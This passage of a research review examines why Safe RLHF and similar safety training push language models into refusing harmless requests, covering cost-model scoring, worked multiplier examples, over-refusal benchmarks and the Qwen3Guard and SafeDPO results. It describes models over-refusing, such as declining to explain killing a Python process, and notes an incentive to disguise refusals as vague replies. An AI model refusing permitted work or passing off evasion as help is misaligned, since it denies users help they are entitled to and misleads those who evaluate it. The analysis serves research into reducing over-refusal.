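Part of the critique still holds after these corrections. Comparisons do leave the lower-ranked of two safe responses closer to zero than its label alone would, so a small error could move it to the unsafe side. The paper also reports false alarms. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the response says that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this harmless reply 0.80, which is on the unsafe side. It also gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone obtain sensitive government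 data and called the method dangerous and unethical. Refusals can therefore trigger false alarms too, at least when they name the danger.

As a remedy, Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons. They fine-tune the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 2,500 labelled prompts and responses, including safe responses that contain sensitive terms. The classifier's score runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. They combine this score with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

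Under this scheme, safety advice and a refusal have the same training target of 0. The loss therefore does not push the refusal's score below that of the advice, or keep making its cost more negative. This should remove the advantage that the ranking term can give to refusals, although the classifier may still score individual safe responses differently.

The researchers compared the two cost models by giving 1,000 prompts to a Safe RLHF model and to their own model. Human experts then judged the responses that each cost model had classified as safe.

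| Model that wrote the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 79 | 7 |
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 714 | 667 | 47 |
| Pandit and colleagues' | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 205 | 12 |
| Pandit and colleagues' | New classifier | 898 | 842 | 789 | 53 |

The new classifier passed far more answers that experts considered both safe and helpful. On the Safe RLHF model's responses, the number rose from 79 to 667. For each cost model, experts judged about nine in ten of the passed responses to be safe, so the new classifier didn't achieve the increase by passing everything.

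The improvement is so large that the baseline is somewhat suspect. Safe RLHF's cost model rejected 906 of the 1,000 responses from a model trained with the same method, whereas Dai and colleagues reported classification accuracy of about 85% and found that only 2.45% of their final model's responses were harmful. In Pandit and colleagues' XSTest results, the older cost model identified just 18 correct answers and 14 correct refusals among the Safe RLHF responses, while human reviewers counted 221 and 179. Pandit and colleagues attribute its failures to sensitivity to keywords, but failures this severe on both safe and unsafe prompts could also come from a difference in how they formatted the inputs or set the threshold.

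The classifier's own result on XSTest is more reassuring, because the benchmark was not in its training data. It counted 225 correct answers and 187 correct refusals among the same responses, close to the human figures. This supports the claim that absolute labels, with training examples chosen to include sensitive terms, can greatly reduce false alarms. The experiment changed both the training data and the loss, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dropping comparisons.

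The classifier showed no sign of being better than the older cost model at excluding empty answers. Among the Safe RLHF responses that passed the classifier and that experts confirmed as safe, 6.6% were unhelpful, compared with 8.1% of those that passed the older cost model. For responses from Pandit and colleagues' own model, the figures were 6.3% for the classifier and 5.5% for the cost model. These differences are small, and nothing in the classifier's training would have taught it to exclude empty answers.

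The reply to the novelist shows the same limitation. The classifier scored it at 0.05, almost perfectly safe, which is correct as a judgement of harm. But the novelist wanted a realistic scene and learned almost nothing about how to write one. Correcting the false alarm made the cost model accept an evasion it had previously penalised.

Pandit and colleagues' labelling rule may even discourage a better reply. They label a response unsafe if it contains information that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's purpose, and leave judgements about intent to future work. A vivid and accurate description of lock-picking could be labelled unsafe, even if the novelist could find the same details in a library book.

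Dropping comparisons may also discard useful information about harm. Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost and found that harmlessness improved much less than with their full cost model. They argue that comparisons give the optimiser a direction to move in. With labels alone, a mildly harmful response and a very dangerous one count as equally unsafe, while a comparison records that one is worse. Human reviewers did prefer Pandit and colleagues' model to a Safe RLHF model on harmlessness, but Pandit and colleagues combined the new classifier with the fixed penalty and leave separating the two effects to future work.

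## Why the optimiser chooses refusal

A lower cost score gives refusals an advantage over good answers in training, but the advantage may be too small to matter. Its size depends on the multiplier, and whether it matters also depends on how much more reward a good answer earns and how often the reference model already refuses. For a fixed multiplier, one formula combines all three factors.

### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

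Consider a single prompt and hold the multiplier λ still. Let q(y) be the reference model's probability of giving response y, and p(y) the trained model's. The optimiser looks for the p that maximises

Σ p(y) · [R(y) − λC(y)] − β · Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

The first sum is the average reward minus λ times the average cost, and the second is the KL divergence, weighted by β.

Adding a little probability to response y changes this objective at the rate R(y) − λC(y) − β · ln(p(y)/q(y)) − β. At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the result. So β · ln(p(y)/q(y)) equals R(y) − λC(y) plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

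p(y) ∝ q(y) × exp((R(y) − λC(y)) / β)

The solution is the same as for ordinary RLHF, with R − λC in place of the reward. Chittepu and colleagues prove this for Safe RLHF's objective, and *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a version that allows several safety constraints.

The odds of a safe helpful answer against a refusal follow directly:

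p(safe) / p(refusal) = q(safe) / q(refusal) × exp((ΔR − λΔC) / β)

ΔR is how much more reward the safe answer earns, and ΔC is how much higher its cost is. If ΔC is positive, raising λ always lowers the odds of the safe answer, even when both responses have costs on the harmless side of zero.

The formula also implies that, as λ rises, responses that cost less than the model's current average become more likely and those that cost more become less likely. Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the costs divided by β. A refusal with a cost far below the others adds to this variance, so a small rise in λ can then lower the average substantially.

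### A worked example

Suppose a model can respond to a risky prompt in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Response | Reference share | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 60% | 4 | +3 |
| Safe helpful answer | 10% | 3 | −1 |
| Refusal | 30% | 0 | −5 |

Let β = 1. At a multiplier of 1, the harmful answer has a weight of 0.6 × e^(4 − 3), or about 1.6, the safe answer has a weight of 0.1 × e^(3 + 1), or about 5.5, and the refusal has a weight of 0.3 × e^(0 + 5), or about 44.5. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares in the last row below.

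| Multiplier | Average cost | Harmful answer | Safe helpful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 0.77 | −3 | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 1 | −4.3 | 3% | 11% | 86% |

A budget of 0 therefore leads to a multiplier of about 0.50, and a budget of −3 to about 0.77. The safe answer earns nearly as much reward as the harmful one, and its cost of −1 counts as harmless, but it is never the most likely response. The harmful answer is the most likely until the multiplier reaches about 0.59, and the refusal is the most likely from then on. The safe answer becomes more likely than the harmful one only at about 0.70, but it is already less likely than the refusal from 0.48. Its share peaks at 24%, when the average cost is also −1.

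Without a KL penalty to keep it close to a reference model, the optimiser in this example would choose safe answers before refusals. Replacing a harmful answer with a safe one gives up 1 point of reward and lowers the cost by 4, a loss of 0.25 points of reward per point of cost removed. Replacing it with a refusal gives up 4 points of reward and lowers the cost by 8, a loss of 0.5 per point. The KL penalty changes this because making a rare response common incurs a large penalty, and refusals start out three times as common as safe answers.

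### What would have to change

The next table lists the shares of harmful answers, safe helpful answers and refusals, in that order, as one number changes at a time. In each case the multiplier takes whatever value meets the budget.

| Change | Budget of 0 | Budget of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51%, 23%, 26% | 15%, 20%, 65% |
| Safe answer's reference share is 40%, with the other two reduced in proportion | 32%, 60%, 8% | 3%, 45%, 53% |
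| Safe answer's reward is 5 | 31%, 63%, 6% | 2%, 46%, 52% |
| β is 0.1 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| Safe answer's cost is −5 | 62%, 33%, 5% | 25%, 65%, 10% |

At a budget of 0, the safe answer becomes the most common response if the reference model gives it more often, the reward model scores it higher, or the KL penalty is weaker. Modest changes would be enough, such as raising its reference share to about 22% or its reward to just over 3.9.

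None of those changes makes safe answers more common than refusals at a budget of −3. The cost model scores a harmful answer +3, a safe answer −1 and a refusal −5, so the average can equal −3 only if the share of refusals is 50 percentage points higher than the share of harmful answers. At least half the responses must therefore be refusals, whatever the rewards and the reference model. The only remedies are a looser budget or a cost model that scores safe answers closer to refusals.

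If the safe answer and the refusal score the same, the safe answer is about 6.7 times as likely as the refusal at every value of λ. But in the last row, where safe answers score −5, the model can meet a budget of 0 while giving harmful answers 62% of the time, because each harmless response offsets more harm.

### The budgets in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues used budgets of 0, −3 and −3 in their three rounds of training. Each round had its own cost model, so these numbers aren't on exactly the same scale, but a budget of −3 still requires much more than harmlessness.

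The invented costs force refusals. Whether the budgets Dai and colleagues used did the same depends on how their cost models scored good answers, and they don't report separate average costs for refusals and safe helpful answers. If typical good answers scored below −3, the budget left room for them. If good answers scored around −1, the model could meet the budget only by giving many responses that scored much lower.

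The KL penalty was weaker than in the worked example, with β set at 0.1. Their code attaches half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. In the formula, this makes β equal to 0.05 × (1 + λ), which is 0.1 when λ is 1. According to the table, a penalty that weak should favour safe answers at a budget of 0.

But the formula describes training that reaches its optimum. Dai and colleagues made only three or four passes through their prompts in each round, using an algorithm that limits the size of each update. The model may not have reached the optimum, in which case its initial behaviour affected the result more than the small β would imply.

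Those starting habits also changed between rounds. From the second round on, the reference model was the previous round's model, so the refusals and safe answers it had learned became part of the new starting point. If the worked example goes through a first round at a budget of 0 and a second at −3, with the same scores, it ends with 7% harmful answers, 35% safe answers and 57% refusals. A single round at −3 produces more refusals, 65%, because the reward is applied only once. Refusals are still the majority after two rounds because the second round has to meet the same budget of −3 with the same scores.

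### Offsetting harm across prompts

Because the constraint limits only the average harmfulness score, a very low score on one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

Peng and colleagues show that training with a constraint on average cost can fail to make a model safer. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit but which still gave unsafe responses to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the constraint did not help. The constraint was already satisfied, so removing the remaining harm would not have improved the training objective.

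They also tested the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released, using the first-round reward and cost models as judges. Although its average cost was −12.50, compared with 6.24 for the original model, and far below every budget that Dai and colleagues had set, only 90.58% of its responses scored as harmless. Its average reward was also 0.71 lower than the original model's. This may not mean that it became less helpful, because human raters in Dai and colleagues' own evaluation found it more helpful than the original.

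Peng and colleagues conclude that some responses become too restrictive while others remain unsafe. Their figures show the unsafe responses more clearly than the overly restrictive ones, because a very low cost could come from a refusal or from a good answer that the cost model scores as very safe. They propose capping the cost, which removes the credit for scoring far below zero.

Averaging also affects harmless prompts. In the solution that Huang and colleagues derive, all prompts share the same multiplier, λ, for a given constraint. If dangerous prompts push λ up, the heavier penalty also applies to harmless ones.

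Suppose the reference model answers a harmless question 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. Let the answer and the refusal have the same rewards and costs as the safe answer and refusal in the worked example, again with β = 1. The chance of refusal is then:

- 0.6% at a multiplier of 0
- 3.9% at 0.50
- 10.7% at 0.77
- 23.2% at 1

The question and the scores are the same in each case. Only the multiplier differs, and harmful responses to other prompts could have raised it. The effect depends on the cost model giving the refusal a lower cost than the answer. If both had the same cost, the chance of refusal would stay at 0.6%.

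### Why refusal is easy to learn

The formula allows a different, optimal mix of responses for every prompt. A real model has to find good responses by sampling them, and an update for one prompt also changes its behaviour on others. Both facts tend to favour refusals.

Safe RLHF sampled two responses to each prompt during training. The optimiser cannot reward a response that is never sampled, however well it would have scored. If a model refuses 30% of the time, about half of the pairs will include at least one refusal. If it gives a safe, helpful answer 1% of the time, only about 2% of pairs will include one.

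Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts. The costs of its responses were split almost evenly around zero. They don't report how many of the harmless responses were refusals, so it isn't clear how common refusals were at the start. But by the end of the first round, at least some of the model's responses to dangerous questions opened with "I cannot answer this question", and the second round used this model as its reference.

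A refusal also requires little new learning, because the model usually only has to learn the first few words. After "I can't help with", the rest is easy to predict. *ShallowDefend* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that safety-trained models differ from their base models almost entirely in the first few tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). To give a useful answer, the model must also get many later tokens right, and the right tokens vary from prompt to prompt.

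Two theoretical papers explain why training concentrates on the opening of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that gradients, which determine how each training example changes a model's parameters, become small for later tokens when the earlier ones already make the continuation likely. Most of the learning therefore happens at the tokens that begin a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients in supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. It attributes this to early tokens affecting every later prediction, while late tokens affect little beyond themselves.

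The argument about RLHF is plausible for Safe RLHF, whose reward and cost models score only the complete response. The opening and the details therefore share the same scores. Across thousands of successful refusals, the details vary while the opening stays nearly the same, so the updates for the opening add up more consistently.

The changes from training aren't always concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. *ShallowDefend* describes a model trained to assess each request and reach an explicit decision before responding. Training changed that model's behaviour throughout the assessment, and most of all near the decision. This suggests that the format of a response affects how much a model must learn before it can refuse.

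### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

A refusal opening that works for every dangerous prompt can also grammatically begin a reply to every harmless one. Whether a model starts to use it for harmless prompts depends on what its internal representations of the two kinds of prompt have in common.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) suggested that refusals share a simple internal mechanism. The researchers studied 13 chat models, some trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with preference optimisation. For each model, they calculated the difference between its average internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. When they added this difference to the model's activity during harmless requests, the model began to refuse them. One model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could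 be dangerous.

Later research has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, summarises work from 2025 that found several directions that can produce refusals. That work also found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that a single direction captures refusals of harmful requests across tasks, but that the directions behind over-refusal vary with the task. A model may therefore have a general refusal mechanism that different kinds of harmless request activate in different ways.

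Some of the similarity between harmful and harmless prompts predates safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to pretraining, during which base models learn to represent toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic as similar. The more similar two prompts are to a model, the more training on one changes its response to the other.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* examined this transfer during supervised training, where a model learns to imitate set responses. It compares two gradients for the same borderline prompt, one for a refusal and one for the correct helpful answer. If an update on harmful prompts has gradient h and step size η, the model's preference for refusing the borderline prompt changes by approximately

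η · (g(refusal) − g(helpful answer)) · h

where the last multiplication is a dot product, which is larger when two gradients point in similar directions. Refusal therefore becomes more likely if h resembles the refusal gradient more than the helpful one. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it did. Gradients from different harmful prompts also resembled one another closely, so they reinforced each other over many updates, while gradients from harmless prompts were more varied.

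This gives a precise reason for refusals to spread even when the training data contains no mistaken refusals. However, the measurements come from supervised learning without a cost budget, on a model that had already received safety training. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of shared parameters, but it also scores the model's own responses, so refusing a harmless prompt during training can lose reward.

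A request's wording can also lead a model to refuse. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate refusal with the harmless words in it. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, these might include "Can you help me" and "create a video".

To test this, they used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts while preserving the rest. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from the cabinet legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed and used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to refuse the original prompts. Before this fine-tuning, the model refused 3.63% of the rewritten prompts. Afterwards, it refused all of them. When helpful examples carried four-fifths of the training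 weight, it refused 71.37%.

Xue and colleagues also made the rewritten prompts progressively less similar to the originals. With the helpful examples included, refusals fell to 45.38% for the least similar versions. Training had increased refusal most for prompts that resembled the training data. The fall was not simply because the less similar prompts sounded more innocent, since the model had refused between 2% and 4% at every level of similarity before training.

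Most of these experiments used supervised learning, but one used reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward for harmless responses and a KL penalty. Supervised training with ordinary instructions as the helpful examples led the model to refuse about 96% of grade-school maths problems. After reinforcement learning, the model refused none of these problems, but its refusal rate on the hardest borderline prompts in OR-Bench rose from 17% to 98%.

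One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that a model samples. If the model never refuses maths problems, there are no such refusals to reinforce, whereas it sometimes refuses borderline prompts from the start. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It shows that refusals can spread selectively under a harmlessness reward, but not how far Safe RLHF would spread them, because it had no separate cost budget and identified refusals by keywords.

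### When a falling multiplier restores helpfulness

The main counter-argument is that Safe RLHF corrects excessive refusal on its own. Once frequent refusals bring the average harm score below the limit, the multiplier falls, and since refusals earn little reward, the model should start helping again.

Dai and colleagues support this argument with their first-round results, in which the multiplier shrank once the model met the budget. They also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Very high or very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

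This comparison supports adjusting the weight, but it doesn't prove that a moving multiplier gives a better final balance. Huang and colleagues show that at the exact optimum, training with the right fixed multiplier gives the same policy as solving the constrained problem. Dai and colleagues tested no fixed weights between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2, so one in either gap might have matched their method. The moving multiplier's advantage may only be that it finds a suitable value automatically.

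According to the formula, the correction works well for the harmless question above. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.50 cuts refusals from 23% to 4%, and all of that probability goes to the useful answer. If ordinary RLHF already produces a model within the budget, Chittepu and colleagues show that the best multiplier is zero. The cost model then has no influence, so the choice between help and refusal depends only on reward.

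As the multiplier falls, the model can replace refusals of a risky prompt mostly with harmful answers. In the worked example, a fall from 1 to 0.77 lowers the refusal's share by 21 points, with 9 going to the safe answer and 12 to the harmful one. A further fall to 0.50 lowers it by another 39 points, with 3 going to the safe answer and 36 to the harmful one, because the harmful answer has the highest reward.

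The multiplier also stops falling when the average cost returns to the budget. If meeting the budget requires many refusals, as a budget of −3 does in the example, those refusals remain at the optimum. The self-correction therefore prevents only the caution that exceeds what the budget requires.

Even a reasonable budget may leave the model too cautious if the multiplier, λ, falls slowly. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, λ changes in smaller steps when it is smaller. With the first round's step size of 0.01 and an average cost 1 point below the budget, λ takes about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5. The next halving takes about 200 updates and the one after that about 400. Increases get faster as λ grows. If the average cost is 1 point above the budget, λ takes about 100 updates to double from 0.5 to 1, but only 50 to double again. Once λ is large, it therefore responds faster to harm than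 to excessive caution.

The optimiser may not settle at the best policy either. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the training problem is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak once policies are limited to those a neural network can represent. Huang and colleagues add that alternating updates to the model and the multiplier may not converge even in the idealised problem. They criticise Safe RLHF for adjusting the multiplier after only a partial update of the model, which can give a misleading estimate of how much the multiplier should change.

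Sampling can also make refusal hard to reverse. In the formula, a useful answer regains its probability as soon as λ falls, however rare it has become, but in training the model must first produce such an answer so that the reward model can score it. If refusals have almost replaced useful answers to some prompts, lowering λ may have little effect because the model rarely produces a useful answer to score. A long period with a high λ can therefore leave habits that a later fall doesn't undo in the remaining training time.

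Peng and colleagues' own Safe RLHF run on Llama3.2-3B looks like an incomplete correction. They set the limit on average cost at 0, but the trained model's average on test prompts was −6.92, and its average reward was 1.20 lower than before this stage of training. With a fully adjusted multiplier, training should have used more of that slack to raise reward. The test prompts may have been easier than the training prompts, and a longer run might have recovered the lost reward. Some of the slack may also have come from safe, detailed answers with very low cost scores, which the figures don't separate from refusals.

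Dai and colleagues report a better outcome for their third round, in which the model's responses moved towards higher reward while most remained harmless. But one of their examples shows that a model can become less willing to answer a particular question even as its average reward rises. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, the second-round model gave several arguments, while the third-round model declined and criticised the idea. Dai and colleagues treat the second-round answer as a successful attack on the model, although a student preparing for a debate could have had good reason to ask for it.

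## What training studies report

Most training studies report a safety rate, the share of a model's responses that contain nothing harmful. A refusal counts as safe, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. To distinguish that model from one that helps safely, researchers also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, especially borderline ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, express the two failures as conditional probabilities:

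over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(harmful response | harmful prompt)

A model that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100% and a harmful compliance rate of 0%. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones scores close to zero on both.

### Benchmarks of borderline prompts

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, many of them with alarming words, and 200 harmful ones. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives this example of a harmless prompt: "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty (a video game)?" The harmful prompts have a similar structure, so a model cannot do well on both sets just by refusing prompts that contain the word "kill". When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama 2 how to kill a Python process, it refused to advise on harming "any living being, including a Python process".

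OR-Bench is much larger. Judging by the margins of error they report, Al Hasan and Biswas used about 80,000 of its harmless prompts and about 650 harmful ones. The harmless prompts rely more on ambiguous intentions than on alarming words. In one, a user wants help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech. Llama 3 8B refused and asked whether it could help with something else.

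XSTest and OR-Bench can give very different over-refusal rates for the same model, so a low rate on one doesn't rule out frequent refusals elsewhere. Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have calculated their XSTest rates by dividing by the entire benchmark, because every rate they report for it is a whole number of prompts out of 450. Dividing by only the 250 harmless prompts makes each over-refusal rate 1.8 times higher. With that correction, the Indian model Airavata-7B refused 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 40.7% of OR-Bench's. The European model Teuken-7B refused 20% on XSTest and 4.6% on OR-Bench.

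### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search responses for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This misses hedges and empty answers that avoid those words. It can also flag useful replies, such as "I can't see what is in your cupboard, but never mix bleach with ammonia."

A model can clearly refuse a harmful request without using any of the usual phrases, so a keyword search can miss the refusal. Kim and Kim trained a model on explanations of why requests were dangerous, after removing the sentences that declined the requests. When they asked it how to blow up a house, it gave no instructions. It replied that doing so was highly illegal and could kill people, and suggested professional help for problems with the home.

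A language model can judge the whole response instead, but the result depends on its instructions. Kim and Kim first gave the judge instructions they had written to assess safety. It labelled responses as compliant even if they offered only vague alternatives, or refused and then made generic suggestions. So they wrote stricter instructions for harmless prompts, under which a response complies only if it fulfils the request in substance, and one that merely seems cooperative counts as pseudo-compliance.

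To check the stricter judge, five graduate students labelled 550 responses to borderline prompts. Kim and Kim measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Against the human labels, the stricter judge scored 0.81, the original judge 0.48, and WildGuard, a classifier that researchers often use to detect refusals, 0.60. All the responses came from a single trained model. Only one student labelled each response, so these figures don't show how often people would disagree with one another.

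Al Hasan and Biswas used two language-model judges from different families and instructed both to count evasion as refusal. Across the models studied, the judges' measurements of over-refusal correlated at 0.990, but their measurements of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that mixed some assistance with disclaimers. Over-refusal is therefore easier to measure consistently than harmful compliance, although two judges that agree can still miss the same empty answers.

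### Rewarding safety alone

One experiment shows how completely a model can turn to refusal when it is not rewarded for helping. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team used a guard model to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained and tested it in two modes, one in which it writes out its reasoning before answering and one in which it answers directly.

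The guard model labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately detects refusals. In the first version of the experiment, it supplied the whole reward:

- 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe
- 0 otherwise, including when it labelled either one controversial

This experiment used safety as a reward rather than a constraint, so it had no cost budget or multiplier. The first version also had no reward for helpfulness, which makes it resemble constrained training in which the multiplier is so large that helpfulness no longer matters.

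The training prompts were the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes both direct harmful requests and requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team sampled eight responses to each prompt and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, since these would teach the model little. This left 13,700 prompts for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

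The second version used a hybrid reward. Another model scored how helpful each response was, and the guard's labels limited that score. If H is the helpfulness score, the reward was:

- min(−10, H) if the guard labelled the reasoning or the answer unsafe
- min(−5, H) if it labelled the answer a refusal
- H otherwise

A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 would therefore receive a reward of 3. If the guard labelled it a refusal, the reward would be −5, and if it labelled it unsafe, −10. Extra helpfulness cannot raise the reward above those limits. Training thus favours refusals over unsafe responses, and it favours safe replies that aren't refusals more strongly than before.

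The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. To avoid grading the models with the same guard used to train them, they measured safety with WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. The last column below gives the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

| Mode | Training | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
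|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct | Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | None | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only model was almost perfectly safe because it refused almost everything. Many of these refusals were justified, since most of the test prompts were harmful. The paper gives no separate refusal rate for the harmless prompts, but a minimum can be calculated if the overall rate covers all 2,210 prompts. In direct mode, the model refused 96.6% of prompts, or about 2,135. Even if it refused all 2,000 harmful prompts, it must also have refused about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64%. The same calculation for reasoning mode gives at least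 49%.

The guard-only reward gave refusals and safe, helpful answers the same score, so it did not directly favor refusal. Before training, refusals made up about a fifth of the responses that WildGuard classified as safe in direct mode, and about a ninth in reasoning mode. Those shares would have stayed about the same if training had only removed harmful responses, but they rose to more than 95% in both modes.

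A likely reason is that a refusal almost always passes the guard, while a substantive reply to a dangerous request sometimes fails. Refusals therefore get a higher average reward, even though both kinds of response get the same reward when they pass. Refusals are also easy to learn and spread readily to other prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that removing a cost model's explicit preference for refusals may not be enough to prevent them.

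Standard capability tests gave little sign of the change. On a set of competition maths problems, the guard-only model's accuracy in direct mode rose from 19.1% to 19.5%, and its scores for coding and scientific knowledge changed by less than 1 point. Its Arena-Hard win rate fell by 1 point in direct mode and 2 points in reasoning mode. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks and the safety rate could easily conclude that training had succeeded.

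### What the hybrid reward changed

With the hybrid reward, safety as judged by WildGuard rose from about 60% to over 97%. Refusals fell slightly in reasoning mode and by more than half in direct mode, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose. The Qwen Team reports that safety improved steadily on the training curves, without the increase in refusals that the guard-only reward produced. These curves use labels from the same guard that supplied the reward, so the final tests with other judges are better evidence.

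Of those judges, Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the hybrid model's direct responses and 16.6% of its reasoning-mode responses as unsafe, several times WildGuard's estimates. The two judges' estimates for the guard-only model were within 0.3 points of each other. Judges have more room to disagree about a reply that engages with a dangerous request than about a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise as safe. Both judges rated the hybrid model much safer than the original, but "over 97%" is the more favourable of the two results.

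If the hybrid model refused 5.3% of all the test prompts, WildGuard found no refusal in its responses to at least 1,880 of the 2,000 harmful ones. The model may have learned to explain the danger, offer legal alternatives or answer a harmless part of the request. It may also have learned to give vague replies that WildGuard doesn't classify as refusals. The paper's figures cannot distinguish these possibilities, and WildGuard could easily have missed vague refusals, since its agreement with people in Kim and Kim's test was only moderate.

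The reward would discourage vague replies only if the helpfulness model scored them poorly. A vague reply that the guard did not label a refusal would earn more than a refusal as long as its helpfulness score was above −5. The penalty also applied to justified refusals, because every training prompt was harmful. This creates an incentive to decline constructively, but also to disguise a refusal when no constructive reply exists.

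The hybrid model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose, meaning that GPT-4.1 picked its answers to general requests more often. But in reasoning mode, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.5% on the maths problems and from 55.9% to 51.2% on the scientific knowledge test.

### Safe RLHF's own results

Dai and colleagues trained their models under a cost constraint, and the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. They also asked people and GPT-4 to compare pairs of models, and converted the results into Elo scores, which were first used to rate chess players.

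| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 363.86 | 237.98 |
| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 363.86 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, so human raters considered the final model much more helpful than the original. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a harmlessness constraint makes a model safe by making it useless.

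However, Dai and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless prompts. They built their own evaluation set from prompts they designed to cover the 14 categories of harm, prompts from open datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. More than half of the original model's responses to this set were harmful. The set can show whether the trained model handles risky requests better, but not how often it refuses harmless ones.

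The meaning of "helpful" is also unclear for such prompts. If a user asks for the ideal murder weapon, one rater might prefer an answer, while another might prefer a refusal that explains the law and suggests somewhere to seek help. The final model gave the second kind of response to this question, discussing laws about weapons and recommending the police, mental health professionals and a crisis centre. Raters could reasonably prefer this to a clumsy or harmful answer, but their preference would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to a novelist who asked the same question.

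One criterion in GPT-4's harmlessness prompt was whether a response "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" controversial political discussions, which gives credit for evasion on political questions. Another was that a response that was already safe should try to provide more helpful information, which counts against bare refusals. GPT-4's harmlessness score therefore combines safety with other qualities, and could rise or fall when a model becomes more evasive.

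The clearest sign of a trade-off in Dai and colleagues' experiments is that fixed weights of 5, 10 and 100 on cost over-optimised harmlessness. More frequent refusals would produce this pattern, but so would vaguer or shorter answers, and the researchers didn't measure which occurred.

### The same method with different raters

Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research ran Safe RLHF while testing their own method, SafeDPO. From their human evaluation, they reached almost the opposite conclusion about helpfulness. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on a public dataset from the Safe RLHF project, then trained it further with each method. For each model, five annotators judged the safety and helpfulness of two responses to each of 100 test questions.

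| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

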